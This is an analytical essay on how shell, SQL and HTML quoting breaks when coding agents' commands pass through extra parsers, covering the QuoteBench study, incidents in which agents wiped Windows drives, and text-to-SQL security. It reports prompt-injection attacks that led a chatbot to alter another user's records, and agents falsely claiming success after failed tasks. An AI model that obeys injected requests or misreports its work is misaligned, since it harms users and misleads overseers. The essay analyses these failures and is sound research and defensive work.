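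A command's meaning can also change when the harness types it into a terminal. Awesome Copilot's *No Heredoc File Operations* is an instruction file that forbids agents in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, from creating files with heredocs. One reason is that tabs meant as indentation trigger the shell's completion feature, which fills in half-typed names and corrupts the file. In *Chat sucked in heredoc>*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes an agent stuck at a prompt where the shell was waiting for the rest of a heredoc.

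An agent can also save the text in a file and put only the file's name in the command. The shell then doesn't interpret the text, but the program that reads the file may still misread it. According to a Cursor staff reply in *Agent `gh pr create --body-file` corrupts Unicode on Windows*, the agent's tools saved files in one character encoding and the GitHub program read them in another, so dashes and arrows in a pull-request description turned into replacement marks.

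### A second shell

The quoting described so far is for one shell, but an agent that works on a remote machine often uses `ssh`, which sends a command to a second shell on that machine. In `ssh server "echo $HOME"`, the local shell replaces `$HOME` first, so the remote machine prints the path of the local user's home directory.

Correct local quoting can disappear on the way. Suppose the agent has learned to put its commit message in single quotation marks:

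```
ssh server git commit -m 'Fix typo in `build.yml`'
```

The local shell reads the quoted text as one word, removes the quotation marks and keeps the backticks. The `ssh` program then joins its arguments with spaces and sends the result as one string. The remote shell receives the message without quotation marks, splits it into words and runs the substitution that the local shell had left alone. To get the message through, the agent has to quote it once for each shell, in the right order. Commands for containers (isolated environments on the same machine) and for automated build services often involve a second shell as well. Li and colleagues measured how much one such extra parser damages commands that are otherwise correct.

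Agents also make the reverse error and quote too much. In *Claude fails to use `rtk proxy` because of quotes* (2026), a user describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed a command to a tool that runs other commands. Claude put quotation marks around the whole of `head -50 app/Models/Domaine.php`, which prints the first fifty lines of a file. The tool received the command as a single word and looked for a program by that full name. This failure was harmless and obvious. The quotation marks would have been right for a tool that hands its argument to a shell, so the correct form depends on how the tool handles its argument, which the command alone does not show.

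### Incidents in ordinary use

To decide what their benchmark should cover, Li and colleagues collected incidents from their own work with coding agents and from public issue trackers. Their own work yielded 86 incidents, 50 with OpenAI's Codex and 36 with Claude. From the issue trackers, they screened 412 candidate reports, read 34 in full and kept 17. Of the 17 they read but excluded, ten were faults of the harness, for example where a product had rewritten the command, and seven were out of scope.

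A report was included only if it concerned a command that the model itself wrote for Bash or a similar shell. The failure had to involve literal text or arguments, the reporter had to give enough evidence to identify the mechanism, and a test had to be able to check the result. In five of the 17 reports, the command was meant to pass through a second parser, such as a remote shell.

The titles of the reports cited in the survey match the mechanisms above fairly well. One Claude Code issue is a request for a way to avoid quoting problems when passing Markdown to programs such as `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool. Another is a complaint that Claude repeatedly fails at heredocs and escaping when it writes files to remote servers, and that the repeated attempts cause delays. Users of Warp, a terminal with a built-in agent, reported failures to create files with heredocs, and a Codex issue is about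 models putting too many quotation marks around shell operators. A report on Google's Gemini CLI is about cmd.exe, the older Windows shell, although the survey is limited to Bash and related shells.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither collection measures how common the problem is. They do not give the number of sessions or commands behind their 86 incidents, so a rate cannot be calculated. The figure of 17 out of 412 is not a failure rate either, because it describes the results of a search of issue trackers. That search could overstate the problem because it looked for quoting problems, or understate it because people may never report a commit message that silently loses a file name. All 17 incidents fit a mechanism in the benchmark, but this is weak evidence that the benchmark is complete, because Li and colleagues designed it around the incidents.

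The survey shows that these failures happen in normal work, with several vendors' products and without an attacker. It also suggests that the usual result is extra work, since an agent that notices the failure has to diagnose it and try again. Li and colleagues report that agents commonly recover by writing the command to a temporary script and running the script.

### How six systems pass a command on

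A string's effect depends partly on its transport, the route it takes from the model to the interpreter. Li and colleagues inspected the source code of six public systems, each at one fixed version: the coding agents Codex, SWE-agent and OpenHands; the agent-building toolkits LangChain and AutoGen; and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use a terminal.

| System | What the model writes | What the harness does with it |
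|---|---|---|
| Codex | A command in a structured tool call | Runs it as the command string of a new shell |
| SWE-agent | The command as plain text | Enters it in a Bash session that stays open |
| LangChain | A command in a structured tool call | Writes it to the input of a shell |
| Terminal-Bench | The command or keystrokes as plain text | Types it into an interactive shell through tmux, a terminal manager |
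| OpenHands | A command in a structured tool call | Cuts it into arguments and starts the program without a shell |
| AutoGen | Code in a structured tool call | Saves it in a temporary file and runs the file |

These differences affect even simple commands. Codex passes `sort guests.txt > sorted.txt` to a shell, and it works as intended. The OpenHands code that Li and colleagues examined runs the command without a shell, so `sort` would presumably receive `>` as the name of another file to read. A tab in a file's text is harmless in AutoGen's temporary file but may trigger completion in an interactive shell. In a session that stays open, an unclosed quotation mark can make the shell treat the agent's next command as part of the quoted text.

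Even with a structured tool call, the model can only write for the transport that its instructions describe.

The inspection covers only six of many systems, all of which change quickly. Li and colleagues classified only where parsers come into play when the code handles a command, and did not measure how often commands fail there. In any of the six systems, the command itself can also introduce a second parser when the agent writes `ssh` or starts another shell.

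### Deleted drives

The most serious incidents involve Windows shells, which QuoteBench leaves out. In several reports from 2026, an agent set out to delete one folder and instead deleted much of a drive. A command that only lists a folder shows the cause:

```
cmd /c "dir \"C:\Old notes\""
```

The agent gives this command to PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, and `cmd /c` starts cmd.exe to run the text in quotation marks. The backslashes are meant to keep the inner quotation marks as part of that text, as they would in Bash or JSON. But PowerShell's escape character is the backtick, as Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) explains. PowerShell therefore ends the quoted text just after the first backslash, and cmd.exe gets a lone backslash where the path should begin. Windows reads a lone backslash as the root folder of the current drive,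 so `dir` lists the wrong files, and a command that deletes folders and their contents without asking starts at the root.

Herter (2026), in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, gives this explanation for a February 2026 case in which a user asked OpenAI's model for a script to remove temporary Python folders and the script emptied the drive. Herter's account is based on the user's Reddit post, and Gizmochina reports the same story.

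A case from June 2026 has much better evidence. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a Cursor user describes asking the agent to move a project folder to another drive. The agent moved the folder, then tried to delete the empty one left behind. About 200 gigabytes disappeared, and the user had to reinstall Windows. With help from another AI model, the user recovered Cursor's stored records from a backup and posted the exact command and some of its output.

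Those records include a statement of intent, which is usually missing. The agent had labelled the command as removing an empty folder from the Desktop, so we can compare the intended structure with what the shell did. The agent's next note attributed the deletion of the drive's root to a problem with quotation marks. A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, but a member of Cursor's staff replied that the incident matched behaviour the company already knew about, in which nested quotation marks can send a deletion to the wrong folder.

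The same form of command emptied most of a D: drive on 28 July 2026. According to *[Windows] Agent Shell*, another report on Cursor's forum, the agent was running the model Grok 4.5 and wanted to remove one temporary folder. The file system logged about 210,000 deletions in about 40 seconds. The command returned an error code because it could not remove files that were in use. The agent concluded that the clean-up had failed, although the error messages listed folders from all over the drive.

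According to all these accounts, the agent meant to delete one folder and nested quotation marks changed the target, but the explanations differ on how. The June user blames the way cmd.exe strips the outer quotation marks. The July user blames a backslash before a closing quotation mark, combined with the shell working inside the folder it had to delete. Staff agreed with the July user that the quoting can break in a way that makes the deletion start at the drive's root. In a third thread, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, staff placed the problem between PowerShell and cmd.exe, though the user there did not post the exact command. The PowerShell explanation best fits the error messages in the June and July cases, which list paths that start with a backslash and no drive letter.

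*Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* describes a less certain case, in which a Codex user reports that a clean-up command of the same form emptied a whole workspace. The user suggests misparsing as the cause, and OpenAI's forum staff passed the report on for investigation without confirming it. A lone backslash would have sent the deletion to the root of the drive, so this explanation does not by itself explain why the user found only the workspace empty.

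In the best-known case, Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted a photographer's entire D: drive in late 2025 (OECD, *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive*, 2025), but the cause is among the least settled. The AI Incident Database attributes the deletion to a path parsing error, but relies on the agent's own review of its logs. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* says that the AI misinterpreted a command to clear a cache, which could equally mean that it made a bad decision and then wrote the command correctly. The software company remio blames an unquoted folder name containing a space, and illustrates this with an assumed path that begins `D:\AI Projects`. But cutting that path at the space would leave `D:\AI`, which is a folder, not the root of the drive.

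## What one extra parser does to a correct command

Few of these incident reports record both what the agent meant and what the shell received, so people still disagree about the causes. QuoteBench, a benchmark that Li and colleagues designed around the incidents they had collected, can record both. It gives a model an exact text to deliver, runs the command the model writes, and compares the outcome with the text byte for byte, which tests the round-trip condition on the payload. The main experiment then sends the same commands through one more shell to separate the model's own mistakes from damage on the way.

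### Tasks with exact answers

QuoteBench has 56 tasks in 14 families. Each family covers one operation, such as writing a file, renaming files or making a Git commit. One task in each family has a harmless payload, and the other three have payloads with awkward contents such as quotation marks, dollar signs, line breaks or a leading dash. The model must answer with a single Bash program and cannot retry after an error. The program runs in a fresh folder with a 15-second limit. A validator then inspects the result, which may be the bytes of a file, the arguments a program received or the Git history. Any answer that produces the right result passes.

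One of the file-writing tasks asks for a file named `out.txt` that contains exactly this text, followed by one line break:

```
back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%
```

The obvious solution is to put the text in double quotation marks after `echo`, and it fails in several ways. Bash runs `date`, replaces `$(pwd)` with the path of the current folder, and ends the quoted text at the first double quotation mark inside it. Single quotation marks work better, although each apostrophe in the text then needs special treatment:

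```
printf '%s\n' 'back\slash and `date` here
'\''single'\'' "double" $(pwd) 100%' > out.txt
```

At each apostrophe, this command closes the quoted text, adds a backslash-escaped apostrophe, and reopens the quoted text. `printf` adds the final line break.

A lenient validator would inflate the scores. To test for this, Li and colleagues spoiled correct results in 197 ways, for example by changing one byte of a file or leaving an extra file in the folder. The validators rejected all 197.

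The main experiment used eight models at their default settings. When their replies went straight to Bash, the models passed between 78.6% and 100% of the tasks, and six passed at least 91.1%. So by July 2026, the strongest models could nearly always quote a difficult payload correctly for one shell they knew about.

### Two prompts and two routes

The extra parser comes from a wrapper, which is a template with one blank:

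`bash -c "__"`

The harness pastes the model's reply into the blank without escaping it. An outer shell parses the double-quoted text first, and an inner shell then parses what is left. In Alata and Gimenez's terms, the template is not intent-equivalent to its intent, because the blank should hold one piece of literal text but also accepts text that closes the quotation marks or starts a substitution. Li and colleagues wrote the wrapper this way on purpose, but it would be a textbook injection mistake if a programmer did it by accident.

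The `printf` command above shows the effect. Inside the outer double quotation marks, the single quotation marks are ordinary characters and protect nothing. The outer shell therefore runs `date` and expands `$(pwd)`. It also takes the two marks around `double` as the end of one quoted stretch and the start of another, and removes them. The inner shell receives a valid command and writes this kind of file:

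```
back\slash and Fri Dec  4 10:15:00 UTC 2026 here
'single' double /home/ana 100%
```

Nothing in this sequence produces an error message, and the command returns the exit code for success.

A model that knows about the wrapper can allow for it by putting a backslash before each character that the outer shell would act on:

```
printf '%s\n' 'back\slash and \`date\` here
'\''single'\'' \"double\" \$(pwd) 100%' > out.txt
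```

The outer shell removes the five new backslashes and passes on the original command. But on the direct path, which has no wrapper, the backslashes stay inside the single quotation marks and end up in the file, so this reply fails.

Li and colleagues therefore varied the prompt and the execution route separately. In one prompt, they told the model that Bash would run its reply exactly as written. The other prompt differed only in one sentence, which described the wrapper but gave no advice on quoting. They ran each reply both directly and in the wrapper, without calling the model again, which gave four pass rates. The first letter of each rate's label stands for the prompt and the second for the route, with R for raw (direct) and N for nested (wrapped). RN, for example, is the pass rate of replies written for direct execution but run in the wrapper.

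An ordinary evaluation would measure only RR and NN, where the prompt matches the route. The difference between these two scores splits into two parts:

NN − RR = (RN − RR) + (NN − RN)

The equation holds for any four numbers because RN cancels. It is useful because each part has a clear meaning. RN − RR, which Li and colleagues call transport damage, compares the same replies on two routes, so the model cannot have caused the difference. NN − RN, which they call compensation, compares two sets of replies on the same route and measures how far the model adapts once it knows about the wrapper.

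Of 56 replies from GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, 53 worked on the direct path, but only 17 of the same replies worked in the wrapper, a loss of 36 tasks (64.3 percentage points). When the prompt described the wrapper, the model wrote new replies and 51 of them worked there, a gain of 34 tasks (60.7 points). The net loss is two tasks (3.6 points), so comparing only the scores of 53 and 51 would make it seem that the extra parser hardly matters to this model.

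### Damage and compensation

The table gives pass rates in per cent and differences in percentage points. An ordinary evaluation would report only the first three columns of figures.

| Model | RR | NN | Gap | RN | Damage | Compensation | NR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.6 | 91.1 | −3.6 | 30.4 | −64.3 | +60.7 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 89.3 | −10.7 | 28.6 | −71.4 | +60.7 | 50.0 |
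| Opus-5 | 96.4 | 89.3 | −7.1 | 30.4 | −66.1 | +58.9 | 42.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 98.2 | 80.4 | −17.9 | 25.0 | −73.2 | +55.4 | 33.9 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 96.4 | 58.9 | −37.5 | 28.6 | −67.9 | +30.4 | 67.9 |
| Opus-4.8 | 91.1 | 57.1 | −33.9 | 26.8 | −64.3 | +30.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7 | 30.4 | −55.4 | 30.4 | −55.4 | 0.0 | 83.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 78.6 | 14.3 | −64.3 | 19.6 | −58.9 | −5.4 | 80.4 |

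Each of the eight models lost between 55.4 and 73.2 points when the harness sent its replies through the wrapper without telling the model. Together, the models produced 415 replies that worked on the direct path, and 292 of these failed in the wrapper.

These losses show how often a correct command contains something that double quotation marks do not protect. They do not measure how badly models write commands, since all 292 replies were correct for the route that the prompt described. The size of the loss therefore depends on the choice of tasks, and three quarters of these tasks have deliberately awkward payloads. But the losses were also large on the 14 harmless tasks, between 28.6 and 57.1 points, or four to eight tasks per model. Models, like people, use double quotation marks and dollar signs even in routine commands.

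The result held when Li and colleagues generated two more sets of replies for every model, with the damage varying by at most 7.1 points between sets. They also wrote 42 hazardous payloads that they have not published, so no model could have seen them in training. GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Opus-4.8 each passed 92.9% of these on the direct path, but in the wrapper their pass rates fell by 73.8 and 76.2 points respectively.

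Compensation differs much more from model to model. Six of the eight recovered between 30.4 and 60.7 points when given one sentence about the wrapper, while Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite recovered nothing. These differences change which model scores higher. Gemini-3.5-Flash beat GPT-5.6-sol by one task on the direct path but trailed it by 18 in the wrapper, even though the prompt was accurate both times.

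The six models' replies to the second prompt lost between 28.6 and 64.3 points on the direct path, probably mostly from unneeded escaping like the five stray backslashes above, so the models had not simply become more careful. In a further test, the prompt described a wrapper with single quotation marks instead. GPT-5.6-sol then passed 53 tasks in that wrapper but only 10 in the double-quoted one, because it had written for the grammar in the prompt and its replies were of little use under any other.

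Adding advice on escaping to the prompt helped mid-ranked models most. Sonnet-4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model, went from 32 tasks to 46, while GPT-5.6-sol fell from 54 to 49. Models also adapted better when the danger was visible in the payload. Compensation averaged 50 points on tasks that write JSON, where the quotation marks are easy to see, but was negative on tasks that search for files by pattern.

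### The same losses over ssh and in JSON

Like the wrapper, the common command `ssh server "..."` puts its contents through two shells. Li and colleagues ran the replies again through a real `ssh` connection from a machine to itself. For seven of the eight models, the loss was the same as in the wrapper. For the eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, one more task passed than in the wrapper.

Another test used a boundary unrelated to shells, the JSON in which harnesses often carry commands. In JSON, a double quotation mark ends a text value and a backslash starts a special sequence. When a serializer escaped these characters, none of the six models in this test lost points. Pasting the reply into a JSON field without escaping it lowered scores by 51.8 to 66.1 points.

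Models make this mistake themselves when they have to write the JSON as plain text. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a case in Terminus-2, a harness that expects a JSON reply with the shell input in a field named `keystrokes`. The model put a C program into that field without escaping its quotation marks, so the parser rejected the whole reply and the command never ran. This is better than the altered file in the `printf` example, because a rejected reply does no damage and the agent can see that something went wrong. A stray quotation mark usually makes JSON invalid, much as a stray bracket invalidates an LDAP filter.

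A parser between the model and its tools can also discard correct calls, making its own failures look like the model's. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) replaced the template and parser that turned one model's output into tool calls. The model's score on a set of simple function calls rose from 0.00 to 0.96 with the same weights.

### Failures that report success

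An agent can repair a failed command only if it notices the failure. In a separate, larger campaign without the wrapper, Li and colleagues collected 8,736 commands from six models, half as raw replies and half as tool calls, and ran each one under two versions of the standard Unix tools. Depending on the combination, between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failures returned the exit code for success. The models rarely failed, so these silent failures made up only about 1% of all runs. Li and colleagues do not give the corresponding share for the wrapped replies.

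An agent could still find the problem after an exit code of zero by inspecting the file, but agents often don't. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents claimed the task was complete in between 44% and 52% of failures on customer-service tests where only the agent could change the records. Those failures include every kind of mistake, many of them unrelated to quoting.

Checking the command before it runs does not help much either. ShellCheck, a widely used program that checks shell scripts for mistakes, flagged 34.6% of the replies that failed only in the wrapper and 11.4% of those that survived. The low detection rate makes sense because ShellCheck was given a correct command without the text that the harness would put around it. A checker would need the finished string, including `bash -c`, and even then it could not detect that the file should have contained the word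 `date` instead of the date itself.

### Extra parsers in real sessions

QuoteBench cannot measure how often such boundaries occur in practice, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) partly measured this in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*. They collected 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex had made on Windows, in 261 work sessions by six developers at one company. They then sent each command along its original route again, replacing the program that would have run it with a probe that reports the text it receives and executes nothing.

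The route changed the meaning of 1,199 commands (about 2.5% of the total). Most of these went through Claude Code's Bash tool. On Windows, that tool uses a version of Bash whose supporting software merges pairs of backslashes and cuts off very long commands. Merged backslashes altered 663 commands that then ran, and 535 of those did the wrong thing without reporting an error.

On Linux, by contrast, commands that a harness passed to Bash as an argument arrived unchanged in every case, including 161,214 Codex calls from outside developers. Some harnesses did alter commands on Linux, because they typed, split or escaped the text before Bash parsed it or gave it to a different shell. A coding agent working on its own Linux machine may therefore never encounter an undisclosed parser like the one in QuoteBench, at least until it sends a command to another machine.

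Yang and colleagues also criticise QuoteBench's method of detecting damage, which compares a route with one reference path. On one Windows route, two successive steps altered commands, and 38 of the 69 failures the route caused became visible only after the researchers repaired the first step. QuoteBench's comparison would have missed those 38 because its reference path bypasses only the first step. This matters less for the eight models in the table, because the experimenters added exactly one parser and knew what it was.

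### Whether better models solve the problem

These results could just mean that models are still getting better at quoting. Three of them, GPT-5.5, Opus-5 and Anthropic's Fable-5, passed all 56 tasks in the wrapper at their best settings, and GPT-5.6-sol missed only one. Scores also rise quickly between versions. At default settings, Opus-4.8 passed 57.1% in the wrapper and its successor Opus-5 passed 89.3%. Li and colleagues queried the eight models on 31 July 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. A working agent can also retry, which QuoteBench does not allow. On this view, a developer only has to describe the route in the prompt, and a good enough model will quote the command correctly.

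When the prompt describes the route accurately, skill clearly matters, and the best models already have most of it. The perfect scores warrant some caution, because each is the best of four or five settings with one attempt per task. Opus-5 passed every task at its second-highest effort setting but missed one at the highest. Even a single, unselected run of 56 successes would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. That calculation treats the tasks as random draws, but Li and colleagues constructed them by hand.

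The larger difficulty is that the skill depends on knowing whether a wrapper is present, and the model may not know. At its highest effort setting, Fable-5 passed all 56 tasks both on the direct path and in the wrapper when the prompt was accurate. When its direct-path replies went through the wrapper, 17 of 56 worked. When the prompt described a wrapper that wasn't there, 20 worked. From its lowest effort setting to its highest, Opus-4.8's score with an accurate prompt rose from 39.3% to 94.6%, using about eight times as many output tokens. Its score in an undisclosed wrapper rose only from 28.6% to 30.4%.

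When the extra parser was undisclosed, scores stayed between 23.2% and 33.9% across all the effort settings of the six models that Li and colleagues tested this way. A model cannot discover an unmentioned parser by thinking longer. A very cautious model could avoid every character that has a special meaning inside double quotation marks, for example by writing it as a numeric code for `printf` to decode. That would make the file-writing reply work in this wrapper, but the reply would break in a wrapper that uses single quotation marks.

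Yang and colleagues tested something close to the claim, which a supporter of the skill explanation could make, that a capable agent will discover the wrapper from the first strange result. They asked 13 models to make a Git commit whose message contained quotation marks, on a Windows route that strips them, and allowed up to six steps. Every model wrote a correct command, but the intended message arrived in 1 of 39 runs, and 19 runs ended with the agent claiming success.

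Agents recovered better in the real sessions, but not reliably. Yang and colleagues identified 306 commands that were valid when the agent wrote them but failed with a parse error because of the route they took. Retrying solved 162 of these. The agents gave up on 30 after further attempts and never retried the other 114. The errors were misleading because each one pointed to a fault in the agent's own text. An agent that believes such a message will rewrite a correct command.

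The logs mislead human readers and automated judges in the same way, which may make the skill explanation look stronger than it is. A language model that read the logs of 102 failures attributed 97 of them to the agent's model. Human annotators, with some corrections from execution evidence, attributed 56 of the 102 to the route.

Describing the route in the prompt may not be enough for weaker models. Yang and colleagues tried this with three older open-weight models on several Windows routes, and it mostly didn't help. One of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 36 task pairs with the description, down from 50 without it, partly because it began joining commands with `&&`, which the version of PowerShell being used does not accept. We can probably infer little about current models from this, given how well the stronger models did in QuoteBench.

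### A rough count over many commands

Small failure rates add up, because agents write so many commands. Suppose that a session contains *n* commands, that a share *h* of them carries text as awkward as QuoteBench's, and that a share *p* of those fails. The expected number of failures per session is

*n* × *h* × *p*

The sessions that Yang and colleagues collected averaged 183 shell calls. In the larger campaign, Fable-5 failed 0.7% of direct-path attempts, the best result of six models, and *p* is set slightly higher here, at 1%. No source gives *h*, so the value used here, one command in ten, is an assumption. The result is 183 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.18 failures per session and 18 per hundred sessions. If between 23.4% and 47.0% of these are silent, as in that campaign, between four and nine of the 18 would return a success code.

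The expected number of failures is the same whether or not they are independent. If they were independent, a given session would have about a 17% chance of containing at least one. Real failures probably cluster, because an agent that cannot quote one commit message will have trouble with the next one too. Fewer sessions would then have a problem, but those sessions would have several.

The assumed values could easily be wrong by a factor of several in either direction. The real sessions provide a rough check. Yang and colleagues found 84 parse errors in commands that were already wrong when the model wrote them, or about 32 per hundred sessions. Some of these may be plain syntax errors rather than quoting mistakes, and the count leaves out every failure that produced no parse error. Still, the count suggests that 18 is not absurdly high. Most such failures would only require a retry, though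 in the June and July deletions a single failure was enough to empty a drive.

A model that made a tenth as many mistakes would bring the 18 down to about two. Suppose the harness instead adds an undisclosed double-quoted wrapper. In QuoteBench, 292 of 415 correct commands, or about 70%, failed in that wrapper. If one command in ten is still awkward, about 13 would fail in every session, at least until the agent or its user worked out what was happening. The tenfold better model would start with almost the same 13 failures, because an extra parser would still read its correct commands before the shell they were written for.

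## Database queries and web markup written by models

QuoteBench's wrapper broke correct commands because the model had no information about the text that would surround them. In database queries and web pages, the division between the model's text and other people's text varies, and advice about injection often does not account for this. A model may supply a single value for a query a programmer has written, or it may write the whole query. It may also write a program that later builds queries from values the model never receives.

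| What the model writes | Template | Blank | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value | The programmer's query | A marked place in that query | The programmer, once, before any value arrives |
| A whole query | None on record | None on record | A user or a program, again for every query |
| A program that builds queries | Part of the model's source code | A variable that gets its value when the program runs | Reviewers and testers, before release |

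### One surname in three settings

Someone wants to look up O'Neill's phone number in a library's table of members. In SQL, text values are written between apostrophes, and this surname also contains one.

If a programmer has written the query in advance, it may look like this:

`SELECT phone FROM members WHERE surname = ?`

A query that contains a parameter, written here as a question mark, is called a parameterised query or prepared statement. Poll explains that the database parses such a query before it puts the values into the parse tree. When the model passes the surname `O'Neill` to a tool with one argument, the database doesn't look for syntax in the name, so every surname gives the same tree. If the programmer had instead pasted the name into the query between two apostrophes, the database would have ended the value after the `O` and rejected the query.

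A model could still make the smaller mistake of escaping a value that doesn't need it. People writing SQL by hand double an apostrophe in a value, and a model with the same habit might pass `O''Neill` to the tool. The database would then search for a name with two apostrophes, find nobody and report no error. The tree would be right, but the round trip would fail because the value had changed, as happened when models added backslashes that QuoteBench's direct path did not need.

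A model that writes the whole query does have to double the apostrophe:

`SELECT phone FROM members WHERE surname = 'O''Neill'`

The ways to escape the apostrophe in a name like `O'Neill` depend on the database. MySQL by default accepts a backslash before the apostrophe as well as a doubled apostrophe, but PostgreSQL normally treats the backslash as an ordinary character and ends the value at the apostrophe. If a model doesn't escape the apostrophe, it usually gets a syntax error and can try again. If it drops the apostrophe and writes `ONeill`, the query is valid but returns no matches.

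Parameters do not by themselves protect a query written by a model. Suppose a tool takes one argument, `query`, and passes it to the database as a prepared statement. If the model has written a surname into the query, the database parses the surname as part of that text, and there is no separate value to insert afterwards. Poll describes programmers who make the same mistake by pasting a user's input into a string and then preparing the string. A better tool would accept a query with question marks as placeholders and a separate list of values. This would handle the surname safely whenever the model put it in the list, but the model could still put it in the query, and it would still choose the rest of the query.

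A parameter also cannot stand for part of a query's structure. Poll's examples are a list of names whose length varies and a search page where users decide the form of the query. Open-ended questions about a database are much like that search page, and answering them is the reason to have a model write SQL.

The result is also harder to check. Many people who ask a model for a query cannot read SQL. A program could parse the query and look for the value `O'Neill`, because the name appears in the request, but it could not easily check whether `members` was the right table.

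In the remaining case, the model writes the library's membership software, which might contain this line of Python:

`query = "SELECT phone FROM members WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"`

The line works for Smith and fails for O'Neill, and an attacker could enter a "surname" that changes the query. A safe version passes the value separately:

`db.execute("SELECT phone FROM members WHERE surname = ?", [surname])`

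Python parses both lines exactly as the model wrote them, so the model's own text passes the round trip. The error occurs later, when the finished program unparses a query incorrectly. The definitions by Su and Wassermann and by Ray and Ligatti apply unchanged, because the model has taken the programmer's place. The remedy is also familiar, and a single test with the surname O'Neill would expose the faulty line.

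### Systems that answer questions in SQL

A text-to-SQL system turns a question in ordinary language into a query. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) examined an early design built with the LangChain toolkit, which put the user's question into a prompt with a description of the tables and ran whatever query the model wrote. It then added the results to the prompt so the model could write an answer.

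Pedro and colleagues built a test website for job advertisements, with a chatbot whose database account could run any statement. One version of the chatbot ran a single query per question, and another could run several. They tried seven representative attacks on GPT-3.5, 30 times each. Every attack succeeded every time in each version it applied to, except one, which succeeded 60% of the time in the version that could run several queries. With LangChain's standard prompt, a plain English request was enough to change another person's phone number, and adding prohibitions to the prompt did not stop the attacks.

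They then tried six other models, including GPT-4. Two were too unreliable for the more complex chatbot. The other four were all vulnerable, although GPT-4 took more effort to manipulate and resisted one attack that needed several steps.

These models are long out of date, so the success rates are only of historical interest. We can also learn little about quoting from them. When the chatbot changed someone's phone number, the model had written a correct `UPDATE` statement, which passes the round-trip test. Pedro and colleagues call this SQL injection because an outsider gets to run SQL, but query parameters would not have prevented it.

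One of the paper's four defences uses a small program to parse the model's query and replace each mention of a protected table in the parse tree with a subquery that returns only the current user's rows. A query for everyone's email address then returns only that user's address. The rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average and blocked the attacks that read other people's records. It works regardless of why the model wrote the query, because it restricts the rows the user can see. The other defences were tighter database permissions, loading the user's own data into the prompt beforehand, and a second model that screened query results.

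*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of current designs, still lists SQL injection and prompt injection among the threats to text-to-SQL systems. Against SQL injection, it recommends parameterised queries, read-only execution and output validation. It also recommends letting people review and override generated queries in critical uses such as finance and healthcare.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a list of risks for applications that use language models, likewise recommends parameterised queries for all database operations that involve model output. This is sound advice for a system that keeps values separate from the query. It doesn't help in one of the entry's own scenarios, in which a user asks a chat feature for a query that deletes every table, because running that query as a prepared statement would still delete the tables.

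Von Hippel and Miyazono locate the fault in the tool, which runs the model's raw SQL without first requiring it to belong to a safe, predefined sublanguage. Such a sublanguage might contain only single `SELECT` statements on a few named tables. A parser could then reject a deletion however the user had worded the request. It would still accept the `ONeill` query, which is wrong but harmless. Von Hippel and Miyazono also mention a project called LANGSEC that enforces policies on AI access to SQL databases, though its developers were apparently unfamiliar with the research field of the same name.

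A tool that accepts only a value from the model can also allow injection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, cite a demonstration by Snyk Labs of command injection in a Model Context Protocol server, a program that offers tools to models in a standard format. In this kind of flaw, the tool's code inserts an argument supplied by the model into an operating-system command. A database tool that inserted its arguments directly into SQL would have the same flaw. Neither the model nor a user could detect it from the tool's name and list of arguments.

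### What a browser makes of a string

A database rejects most malformed queries, but a browser rejects almost nothing. The HTML standard specifies how to continue after every kind of error, so a browser finds some structure in nearly any string. Suppose a model writes this paragraph about a program:

`<p>Stop when a<b holds.</p>`

The browser takes the `<b` in `a<b` as the start of a bold tag. It reads everything up to the next `>` as part of that tag, including the paragraph's closing tag. The reader sees "Stop when a", and the text that follows on the page turns bold. The browser would have shown the sentence correctly with spaces around the less-than sign, as in `a < b`.

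In Alata and Gimenez's terms, the set *F* of possible injections for a blank in a web page contains nearly every string. A stray bracket therefore changes the page slightly without causing an error, and the agent will not notice unless it looks at the page.

HTML also contains other languages, and the correct form of a value depends on where it stands. Here is the company name O'Neill & Co in four positions, correct each time:

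```
<p>O'Neill &amp; Co</p>
<input value='O&#39;Neill &amp; Co'>
<a href="/search?firm=O%27Neill%20%26%20Co">Search</a>
<script>let firm = 'O\'Neill & Co';</script>
```

In ordinary text, the apostrophe is harmless, but an ampersand can start a code for a special character, so the writer replaces it with `&amp;`. The second line puts the name in an attribute, a setting inside a tag. Apostrophes surround this attribute's value, so the one in the name needs a code too. Without the code, the input box would contain only the letter O.

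In the web address on the third line, an ampersand separates one search term from the next, so the writer has to encode an ampersand within a term as `%26`, its URL code. The HTML code `&amp;` would not be enough, because the browser turns it back into an ampersand before requesting the address. The server would then receive a search for "O'Neill " and a second, meaningless term. As with a command sent over `ssh`, the text passes through two parsers and has to be escaped for both.

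The last line is JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, which escapes an apostrophe with a backslash. Browsers do not decode HTML codes inside a script, so `O&#39;Neill` would stay as written and might later appear on the page that way.

As Poll points out, a program therefore cannot choose the right encoding until the value's destination is known. A model that writes a whole page has that information, but it has to switch encoding rules several times within a few lines, and most of its mistakes will not stop the page from loading.

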